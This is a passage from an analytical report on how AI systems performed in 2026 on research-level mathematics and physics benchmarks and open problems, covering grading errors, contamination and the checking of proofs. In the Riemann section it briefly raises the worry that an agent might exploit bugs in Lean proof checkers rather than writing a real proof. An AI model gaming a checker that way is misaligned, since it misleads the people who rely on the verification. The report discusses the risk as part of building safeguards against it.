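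Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, gave Castelvecchi another explanation. The unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, in either their subject or the ideas of the proof, though they were not clearly harder. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought that some attempts lacked one last unexpected idea, while others had the right structure but failed on the details.

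The referees' reports are consistent with both accounts. AI proofs often covered the routine parts in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrongly credited one of Guth's papers with a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove. But ProofCouncil's proof on problem 5 was new, impressed the referees and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

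### October 2026: nine of ten

The third round, in October, used ten new problems whose human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. Systems could lose points for a wrong answer, so submitting nothing was sometimes better. A proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 for correctness, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which also lists the results.

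| System | Main model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, used directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem received at least one correct solution. Siege declined to answer five problems, so its score partly reflects caution. MerLean did worse than one of its base models did alone, which shows that a harness does not always improve performance.

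The First Proof (2026) announcement puts the gain since June at two problems each for ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. ProofCouncil's figure counts the problem it lost to server failures in June as solved, and on graded answers alone it gained three. The cost fell from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil. The writing improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

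Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In May, Epoch AI estimated that such models were about four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. First Proof concludes that the gap in research mathematics is much wider, and the difficulty-spread model supports this. In the narrow example, a model four months behind one that solves 70% of problems should still solve about 43%, and its chance of failing all ten would be below 1%. A poor harness could also explain some of the failure. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

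### What a set of ten problems can establish

The rise from 2 of 10 in February to 6 of 10 in June could easily be luck. If chance alone divided the 8 successes between the two rounds, the split would be at least this uneven about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With 20 problems in each round and the same percentages, this would happen about 2% of the time.

The same calculation gives 30% for ProofCouncil's rise from 6 to 9 and 65% for the OpenAI models' rise from 5 to 7. Only the longest comparison is convincing. The best public result rose from 2 in February to 9 in October, which would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time, but the February result came from models used directly and the October result from a harness.

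All these calculations assume that the problems in each round are random draws from the same population, which they clearly aren't. The limit on the length of the human proof rose from five pages to eight and then to twelve. If problems with longer proofs are harder, the scores understate the progress. The grading, the penalty for wrong answers and the rules on human help also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate.

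Within these limits, OpenAI's public models make the most consistent series, because each was tested without an outside harness.

| Date of test | Model | Solved | Narrow example, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro | at most 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Around June 1 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 45% |
| Early October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 72% |

The last column comes from the difficulty-spread model with a narrow spread and ability doubling every four months. It fits the results closely without a jump in ability. This is weak support for steady improvement, since three scores, each out of ten, would fit many other curves too. The organizers could learn much more by testing old models alongside new ones on each new set of problems. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the October problems, the two sets would be about equally hard for it, and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra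 would no longer depend on assuming that the sets are equally hard.

### FrontierMath by difficulty tier

FrontierMath is a much larger test, with 338 problems that are also unpublished, as *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) notes. Because the problems are grouped into tiers of difficulty, researchers can measure how much later AI systems succeed on the hardest problems than on easier ones.

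When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, before Tier 4 existed, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. By October 2025, the best single-run scores were 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 13% on Tier 4. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on Tier 4.

Success came slightly earlier on the easier tiers than on Tier 4. In the difficulty-spread model, the distance between Tier 4's 13% and the easier tiers' 29% is a little over a fifth of the distance between 10% and 90%. If both sets of problems have the same spread and the rise from 10% to 90% takes a year, Tier 4 was two or three months behind. Tier 4 had only about 50 problems at the time, so the true lag could have been from under a month to about five months.

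The later scores give a looser upper limit on the lag between Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, one that doesn't depend on the model. Scores on Tiers 1–3 can't have reached 90% before October 2025, and scores on Tier 4 had passed 90% by September 2026, so the lag at that level was less than eleven months.

The score on Tier 4 rose from 13% to 98% in eleven months, about as fast as the weak form of the threshold claim requires. Some of the increase may not reflect better models, because Epoch AI corrected a large share of FrontierMath's problems during that time.

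The result gives the strong form some support, but only for one kind of problem. Every problem in the tiers has an answer that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but failed on three of First Proof's ten October problems, which required a complete written proof. Success on the easier tiers was a good guide to performance on harder problems of the same kind, but a less reliable guide for proofs, where a correct conclusion does not count as a solution if the argument has a serious gap.

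### How physicists built TheoPhysEval

TheoPhysEval avoids the labor of grading proofs by requiring only final answers. Chandra and fellow physicists built the benchmark by inviting experts in different areas of theoretical physics to contribute problems related to current research. Each problem needed a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up.

Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their recent papers, so that the original answer no longer applied but the method still worked. Supervisors often give new graduate students such exercises. The collection covers eleven areas, from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it.

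Contributors were asked for the hardest problems they could devise, but no problem was excluded for being solvable by AI. This makes the set a better sample of difficult physics calculations than one filtered against current models, and it means a change in the filter can't explain a high score.

One of the problems concerns a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, in a curved space with four dimensions. It asks for the Page time, the moment when the entropy of the radiation stops growing. A solver would go through four steps:

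1. Find a 2020 paper that treats a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Solve the new equations numerically. They break down at the end points, so the solver has to approximate the solution there with a series. A "shooting" method then guesses the starting values, follows the solution across and adjusts the guess until the other end fits.
4. Compare the areas of two kinds of surface to obtain the time.

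Raju, who had co-written the 2020 paper, needed about a day to adapt the old calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days. The work involves a chain of steps, and an error in any of them ruins the result. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight GLM 5.3 found the paper but went wrong by using its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

When the natural answer to a question was a formula, the physicists added numerical values to the question so that a program could compare numbers. Otherwise, a grader would have had to recognize the same formula in many forms. After the final runs, they found that two questions did not specify a convention, and they accepted every convention the agents had used.

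### The scores of five agents

Each agent could write and run programs, and it attempted the problems once with web search and once without. There was no limit on cost, but most problems had an eight-hour time limit.

| Agent | With web search | Without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
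| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. The only problem it missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

Each agent had only one run under each condition, so small differences in score could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Astra solved every problem that Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more. If the two agents were equally good, all three differences would still favor the same agent a quarter of the time. The gap between these two and the other three agents is far too large to be due to chance.

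Some of the problems are linked, so one error can affect several answers. GLM 5.3 did worse with web search than without it because, in the run with web search, it made a sign error near the start of a linked set of problems on the electronic structure of materials, and the error carried through the rest.

Removing web search made little difference overall, although many of the problems need formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. Keeping the problems unpublished can't prevent this kind of prior exposure, but human experts have it too. A physicist who knew the relevant formulas by heart would still have to adapt them and carry out the calculation.

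### What lay behind the rise from 60% to 98%

The rise in physics scores in autumn 2026 is one of the steepest on record for a scientific test. Kagan-Kans's account allows the rise to be divided into stages.

| Stage | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary results, September | about 60% | leading models on an unfinished set |
| Full set, original answers | nearly 90% | GPT-6 Astra on all 50 problems |
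| Full set, corrected answers | 98% | the same run, graded again |

The last stage of the rise, roughly ten percentage points or about a quarter of the total, came from correcting the human solutions rather than from any improvement in AI. The physicists gave GPT-6 Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response was that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them, which showed that GPT-6 Astra's answers were right. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now uses GPT-6 Astra to look for errors in his old papers.

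In the earlier stage, when scores rose from about 60% to nearly 90%, the physicists both tested a newer model and completed the problem set. If the problems added late were easier than the first ones, they account for part of the increase, and if they were harder, the models improved by more than the increase in scores. Running the September models on the final 50 problems would separate the two effects and cost a few hundred dollars at most.

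The faulty answers must have lowered the September score as well. If a tenth of the answers in the unfinished set were wrong, and errors were no more common on hard problems than on easy ones, a measured score of 60% would correspond to a true score of about 67%. In the narrow example, going from 67% to 98% takes about nine months, compared with ten months from 60%. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is 89%, the bottom of its range, the rise takes between four and five months.

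If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, steady improvement in ability could explain the whole rise, allowing for the sudden gains that come with a new model. If the true rate is 98%, then probably either ability improved by more than the steady trend or the added problems were easier.

### Why near-perfect calculation has not brought breakthroughs

Chandra and colleagues' main explanation for the lack of breakthroughs by agents working alone is that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it, and then turn that question into something they can calculate. Every problem in the test starts after that work is finished.

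Chandra and colleagues also describe two weaknesses they have noticed in current agents. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is still interesting, but agents are not good at this. Agents asked to propose new problems also tend to concentrate on details that physicists find dull. They say that they can't quantify these impressions, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they are making no prediction about future systems.

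The test is a limited measure of whether an agent can make breakthroughs. The organizers had advised contributors to publish important results directly, so the collection contains no major open problems. Two agents might both score 98% even if only one of them could solve such problems.

The first part of the explanation is persuasive because it also fits the contrast with mathematics, where AI agents have solved important open problems. A famous conjecture is already a precise question that mathematicians agree is worth answering, so an agent can start work on it at once. Physics has fewer such questions. The claims about taste and flexibility are harder to assess without a test, and it is unclear whether these skills will improve along with calculation or need separate training.

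Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version of the test. The contributors had supplied the hardest problems they could, and he thought they were close to the limit of the well-defined calculations people can do. Open research has harder questions, but nobody knows the answers yet.

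## Expert audits: how faulty questions and grading hide ability

Sous (2026) reports in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of TheoPhysEval but scored no higher than 32% on CritPt, an older test of research-level physics. Such a large gap between two tests of similar work suggests a fault in one of them. In their audit, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team that included Sous, concluded that CritPt and five other physics benchmarks substantially understated what models can do.

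### How errors create a false ceiling

Suppose a model really solves a share s of a benchmark's questions. The grader wrongly rejects a share f of its correct solutions and wrongly accepts a share g of its incorrect ones. The measured score is then

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

A test may reject a correct answer because the reference answer is wrong, the question has two reasonable readings, or the grading program doesn't recognize the answer in an unfamiliar form. If g is close to zero, as it should be when answers are hard to guess, the score can't exceed 1 − f, however good the model is. With f = 60%, the ceiling is 40%, and a model that improves from 10% to 80% seems to improve from 4% to 32%. Fixing the test then raises the same model's score from 32% to 80%, which looks like a jump in ability.

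A benchmark can work well for years and become misleading just as models begin to solve it, because faults that barely affect the results of weak models can cause most of the recorded failures of strong ones. Suppose 10% of correct answers are marked wrong (f = 10%). If a model solves 20% of the questions, the grader counts 82% as failures, and only about one in 40 of those is false. If a model solves 95%, the grader counts 14.5% as failures, and two thirds of those are false. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, who produced *Omni-MATH-2* (2026), a cleaned version of a mathematics benchmark, address this problem in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Becomes Smarter Than The Judge*.

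The size of the effect varies a lot. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports that more than half of the problems in a formal mathematics benchmark had a formal statement that didn't match the informal one. After the researchers corrected these and other errors, the best accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. But when Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing company, replaced its language-model graders, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point.

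### CritPt's low scores

More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's 71 challenges from their own research. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares the challenges to warm-up exercises for junior graduate students. The answers are numbers, formulas or short Python functions. After the model answers a challenge, a second step puts the answer into a fixed code format, and a program compares it with an official solution. Zhu, Tian and colleagues published one challenge with its solution and kept the solutions to the other 70 private.

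In September 2025 the best model without tools, GPT-5, averaged 4.0%. It scored about 10% with coding tools and 11.7% with web search as well. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 9.1% without either, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.2 reached 11.6%. In April 2026 Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), software that splits a problem among separate AI agents, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 17.7% to 31.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 32.3% on its own.

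After that, progress nearly stopped. The highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* is 35.7%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### The Yale-led audit

Ansari and colleagues used only text questions with a definite final answer, and sorted GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent failures by cause. A model error means the question and reference answer are sound but the model is wrong. A grader error means the model is right but the evaluator rejects its answer. A benchmark error means the question or reference answer is defective.

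Physics PhD students reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on four of the benchmarks: PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions). The team dropped the defective questions. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, specialists reviewed every question in the sample and repaired the defective ones where they could. The team then reran the models and used a language model to judge whether their answers matched the reference answers.

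The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are mean@4, except for the first CritPt score, which is an average over five attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
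| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the first four benchmarks, reviewers blamed the model for only 12 of 250 rejected answers.

One grader error concerns a PHYBench question about three identical balls that touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top. The question asks for the tension in the rope if each ball weighs P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6·P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

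P/(3√6) = √6·P/(3 × 6) = √6·P/18,

so the two are equal. PHYBench's grader measures how many edits separate two formulas, and it gave the correct answer zero.

One repaired CritPt question asked for the lowest energy, to three decimal places, of a small lattice in the Kitaev honeycomb model, a standard model of interacting spins on a hexagonal lattice. It gave the interaction strength but not the formula for the energy. Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialist added the formula with Pauli matrices, which left the physics unchanged and gave the question a single answer.

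Every CritPt problem was meant to state its symbols, conventions and units to prevent such ambiguities, and most went through at least three rounds of revision. According to Epoch AI, each challenge received more than 40 hours of expert review on average. Specialists in the Yale-led audit still found defects in 21 of the 56 challenges they checked.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 retained questions. In these cases, it often did the physics correctly but answered a slightly different question. For example, one HLE question asked for the sum of three factors. The model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals in all four attempts.

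### What closed the gap on CritPt

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges before anyone had repaired a question, so the repairs explain only about 5 of the 55 points between 32.3% and 87.5%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which include more than grading. Artificial Analysis had run the model without tools, whereas in the audit it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could run programs. In 2025, tools alone more than doubled GPT-5's score on CritPt.

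The choice of challenges matters less. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 14 challenges that the audit left out, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, compared with 82.6% on the challenges the audit included.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, so its scores can be compared more directly. Its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Even if all its original successes had been among the 54 retained challenges, it would have scored only 23% on them. Better grading and repaired questions must account for most of the remaining 32 points, so the original evaluation rejected a large share of correct answers.

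The other models' results fit the formula for a false ceiling quite well. For five of the six models, the corrected score is 2.6 to 3.1 times the original, as expected if the old evaluation rejected a roughly constant share of correct answers. The exception is Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the six, which rose from 5.4% to 28.2%. Ratios of 2.6 to 3.1 imply a ceiling of about 32% to 38% on the original test, a range that includes the record of 35.7%. This estimate is rough because four of the five models gained tools between the two tests.

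Adjusting GPT-5's original CritPt score of 4.0% by these ratios gives 10–12%, or 21% if Qwen's ratio applies. With sound grading, then, the best score rose from between 10% and 21% to 87.5% within a year, partly because of tools. In the narrow example of the difficulty-spread model, steady improvement produces such a rise in 11 to 14 months, so it is enough to explain the change. Faulty grading hid most of the rise until the correction made it appear all at once.

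### Weak points in the audit

The audit is least convincing on HLE-Physics. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Reviewers judged 86 of those 98 questions defective, and the team dropped them. The model had already matched the published answer at least once on 104 of the remaining 116 questions, so its score on that set was bound to be high.

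On HLE-Physics, a score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. The same number out of 116 questions gives 82%, slightly more than the corrected score of 78.7%, so dropping questions is enough to explain the whole rise. The same calculation gives only 30% on PHYBench and 18% on PRISM-Physics, so the rise to over 90% on those benchmarks must come mainly from better grading.

Dropping defective questions is legitimate if the reviewers identified them correctly. Two reviewers independently assessed 84 of the 98 HLE questions. They disagreed on 24, and in 13 of those cases one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled every disagreement. If the team wrongly dropped all 13, putting them back as failures would reduce the corrected score from 78.7% to about 71%, still far above 47.3%. A bias shared by the reviewers would be harder to detect.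 Reviewers of these four benchmarks worked with a preliminary AI-written review, which may have made them too willing to side with the model.

On the same four benchmarks, the reviewers did not check answers that the original graders had accepted, so GPT-5.6 Sol kept the credit if it made the same mistake as the question writer. The audit was therefore much better at finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

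CritPt's official solutions are private, so a single reviewer, who could use AI tools, worked out the reference answer to each challenge. If a reviewer relied on a model that tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, some of Sol's wrong answers would be marked correct. Ansari and colleagues point to a separate audit by Anthropic, which obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements. On the corrected set, the company's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. This is useful support, but Anthropic benefits from high scores and used a different set of questions and a different judge.

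### Corrections by the benchmarks' makers

CritPt's authors have not replied directly, but they have since revised the benchmark. For CritPt v2, they and other physicists corrected errors, typos and underspecified statements, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In November 2026 the authors also made their grader more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model.

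When CritPt v2 came out, seven frontier models solved the same 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%, higher than any score on the original version. This result doesn't depend on the Yale reviewers' answers, because CritPt's own server did the grading. But the models could now run code, so the corrections are not the only reason for the improvement.

Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 challenges out of its overall index and counts only the other 40. A model that solves 80% of the full set will usually score about 65% on this harder part. Leaving them out also makes any remaining faulty challenges a larger share of the score, because models can't consistently solve a challenge whose official answer is wrong. Three such challenges would be 4% of the full set but 7.5% of the harder part.

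FrontierMath had errors on a similar scale. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). These changes affected 43% of the original problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. If each error made the accepted answer wrong, a model that solved every problem in Tiers 1–3 correctly would have scored 57%, the same share that all models together had solved by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since some errors probably did not affect the answer. But the errors weaken the evidence from GPT-5's 100 extra attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, because some of those problems may have had a wrong official answer.

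The corrections can't explain much of the rise on Tier 4 from 13% to 98%. Even if models could not have gotten credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, a score of 13% on the old set would be only about 21% on the remaining problems.

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions partly by testing them on models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, and favored those the models got wrong. This can raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and the models solve half of the other 90. Keeping only the questions the models appear to fail leaves 45 sound questions and 10 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 18%. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organization, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

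The filter also lowers the scores of the models used to select the questions. Artificial Analysis therefore discourages comparing these models with later ones, because doing so would exaggerate progress. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

Expert screening does not always eliminate faulty questions and grading. In 2024 OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, an expert-screened version of a benchmark built from real software issues. Ansari and colleagues note that later audits found further defects in software benchmarks, and in 2026 OpenAI explained why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the coding ability of frontier models.

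### Errors that raise scores

Wrongly accepted answers inflate scores most at the start of a rise, when models solve few questions. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that solves 2% of the questions scores about 7%, while one that solves 90% scores 90.5%. A forecaster who treats the first few successes as an early sign of progress may be counting mostly grading errors.

Contamination can raise a score at any stage. A model that has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions and can solve 30% of the rest scores 44%. If its successor has memorized half of the answers and still solves 30% of the rest, it scores 65%, a jump of 21 points without any improvement in problem-solving.

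It is hard to measure how much contamination contributes to scores. After correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools averaged 90% on the three benchmarks that use public exercises and exams, and 66% on the three with original questions by experts. Memorized answers could explain part of the difference, but the original questions are also harder. A clean measurement would need new questions that are as hard as the public ones.

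Faulty reference answers can also reveal memorization, because a model that has memorized a wrong answer will repeat it. The answers to Humanity's Last Exam are public, but GPT-5.6 Sol was evidently not reciting them on the 86 physics questions that reviewers judged defective, since the grader had rejected all of its attempts. Reviewing the 104 questions on which the grader accepted at least one attempt would be more informative. If physicists found that the model had matched many wrong reference answers, memorization would be a likely explanation.

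OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its reported 98% on Tier 4 warrants some caution. Epoch AI could test whether access helps by comparing how OpenAI's models score on those problems and on the rest, then doing the same for other companies' models.

Agents can also look up answers during the test. Kimi K3 could search the web in the Yale-led audit, so its corrected score of 73% on HLE-Physics may include answers it found online. Artificial Analysis runs CritPt v2 without internet access. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives an attempt zero if a scan of the agent's actions shows that the agent looked up the solution.

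## Open problems as a test of AI

Open problems have no answer key that could wrongly reject a correct solution, and nobody can look up the solution unless it was published in an old paper and forgotten. They are therefore a good test of the strong form of the threshold claim, which predicts that early success on closed-ended research problems will lead to success on harder work. In 2026 AI systems solved a series of open problems in mathematics, including two that carried million-dollar prizes, but it is much less clear how often they failed.

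### From an Erdős problem to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Outcome | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem 728 | solved | AI agents |
| May | Unit distance conjecture | false | internal OpenAI model |
| By July | Jacobian conjecture | false in three or more dimensions | work with Anthropic's Fable |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | a smooth flow can break down | internal OpenAI model |
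| October | 377 separate results | released together | OpenAI's AI |
| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | false | OpenAI's AI, and an internal Claude model |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | true | a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude |

The first two problems come from a list of about 1,200 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to a New York Times article that New Savanna (2026) quotes. The unit distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Jacobian conjecture gives a simple condition under which a set of polynomial equations should be reversible. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the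 problem's size. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate.

AI solved open problems before it had mastered closed-ended ones. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was 13% in October 2025, and agents solved the Erdős problem three months later. In February public models solved at most two of First Proof's ten questions, and by the end of May an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The easiest open problems are evidently easier than the hardest closed-ended ones. The difficulty of the hardest problems that AI could help solve rose quickly during the year, and the Navier–Stokes solution came only eleven months after the 13% score on Tier 4.

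Physics has a comparable case, although it is a calculation rather than a conjecture. In September Claude calculated a quantity describing collisions of six particles to a precision of nine "loops", in a simplified theory that physicists use to test their methods. The previous record was eight, set by Lance Dixon and others in 2023. 吕 (2026) reports in *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Claude did the calculation by two methods, for about $1,000 to $2,000 each, without researchers' continuous involvement. Dixon, who helped check the result, had thought a direct nine-loop calculation too hard. But Claude mostly used tools that physicists had built over many years. TheoPhysEval tests the same kind of work, but here nobody knew the answer, so the result is good evidence that success on closed-ended calculations carries over to open ones of the same type.

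### How mathematicians checked the results

Four of the six named results have proofs written as code in the programming language Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The other two are the unit distance and Jacobian results. Nine outside mathematicians verified the unit distance result, according to The Decoder. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an explicit list of polynomials, so anyone can confirm by calculation that it meets the conjecture's condition and still sends two different points to the same point. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

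The Riemann proof received the most elaborate check. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

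1. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The last point matters because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Breitner had not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

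### How much people guided the work

Dimitrov (2026), in *SolutionsX*, calls the Erdős solution the first fully autonomous one. Anthropic says its internal model found the core algorithm against the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. Most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much more active role for OpenAI's staff. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in roughly 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents there from other famous problems, gave them the frictionless solution, and switched to a further-trained version of the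 model. They also shared the most useful ideas from each group with others. The group that succeeded had received this help and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

The agents seem to have done most of the mathematics, while people decided where to look and when to concentrate effort. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

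OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The rumor turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Using Anthropic's models and an approach by two other mathematicians, they had proved on August 15 that frictionless flows can break down, as Scientific American reports. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before its release, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models. Even a vague rumor that a problem has been solved is useful information that a benchmark would not normally provide.

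The Riemann proof took the most human guidance, with Alpöge working with Claude for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge started in an easier setting, then moved the work to one where two ideas looked likely to combine, and that he credits Claude with an essential idea near the end. Because of this guidance, the year's most famous result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

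### Missing failures and chosen problems

A count of solved problems is hard to interpret without a count of attempts. If OpenAI's models got 377 results from 400 problems, they succeeded 94% of the time, but if they tried 40,000, the rate was less than 1%. With more attempts, the best result is also likely to be more impressive, even if the model stays the same.

The September project is a partial exception, because OpenAI says it tried all six open Millennium problems. It solved one. But the agents working on the other five, including the Riemann hypothesis, had only a few days before the staff began moving them to Navier–Stokes.

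Failures tend to become public when they produce something else of value. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a bound on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of Riemann's function satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came three months later, so the failed attempt was a poor guide to how close success was.

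By mid-2026, a community tracker had recorded AI contributions to more than a hundred of the nearly one thousand Erdős problems in the database that Dimitrov describes. That is a rough share of a little over 10%, but many of the contributions were rediscoveries of overlooked results already in the literature, so the share of new solutions is lower.

People also choose problems that look tractable. "Open" can mean that generations of experts have failed, or only that nobody has tried recently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that there are many open problems that humans have not directly tackled for years. Some open problems are easier versions of famous ones. In September an anonymous user used GPT-6 Astra to prove an easier version of Goldbach's conjecture. The original conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The easier version allows any two numbers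 that each have an odd number of prime factors, which includes the primes and many other numbers.

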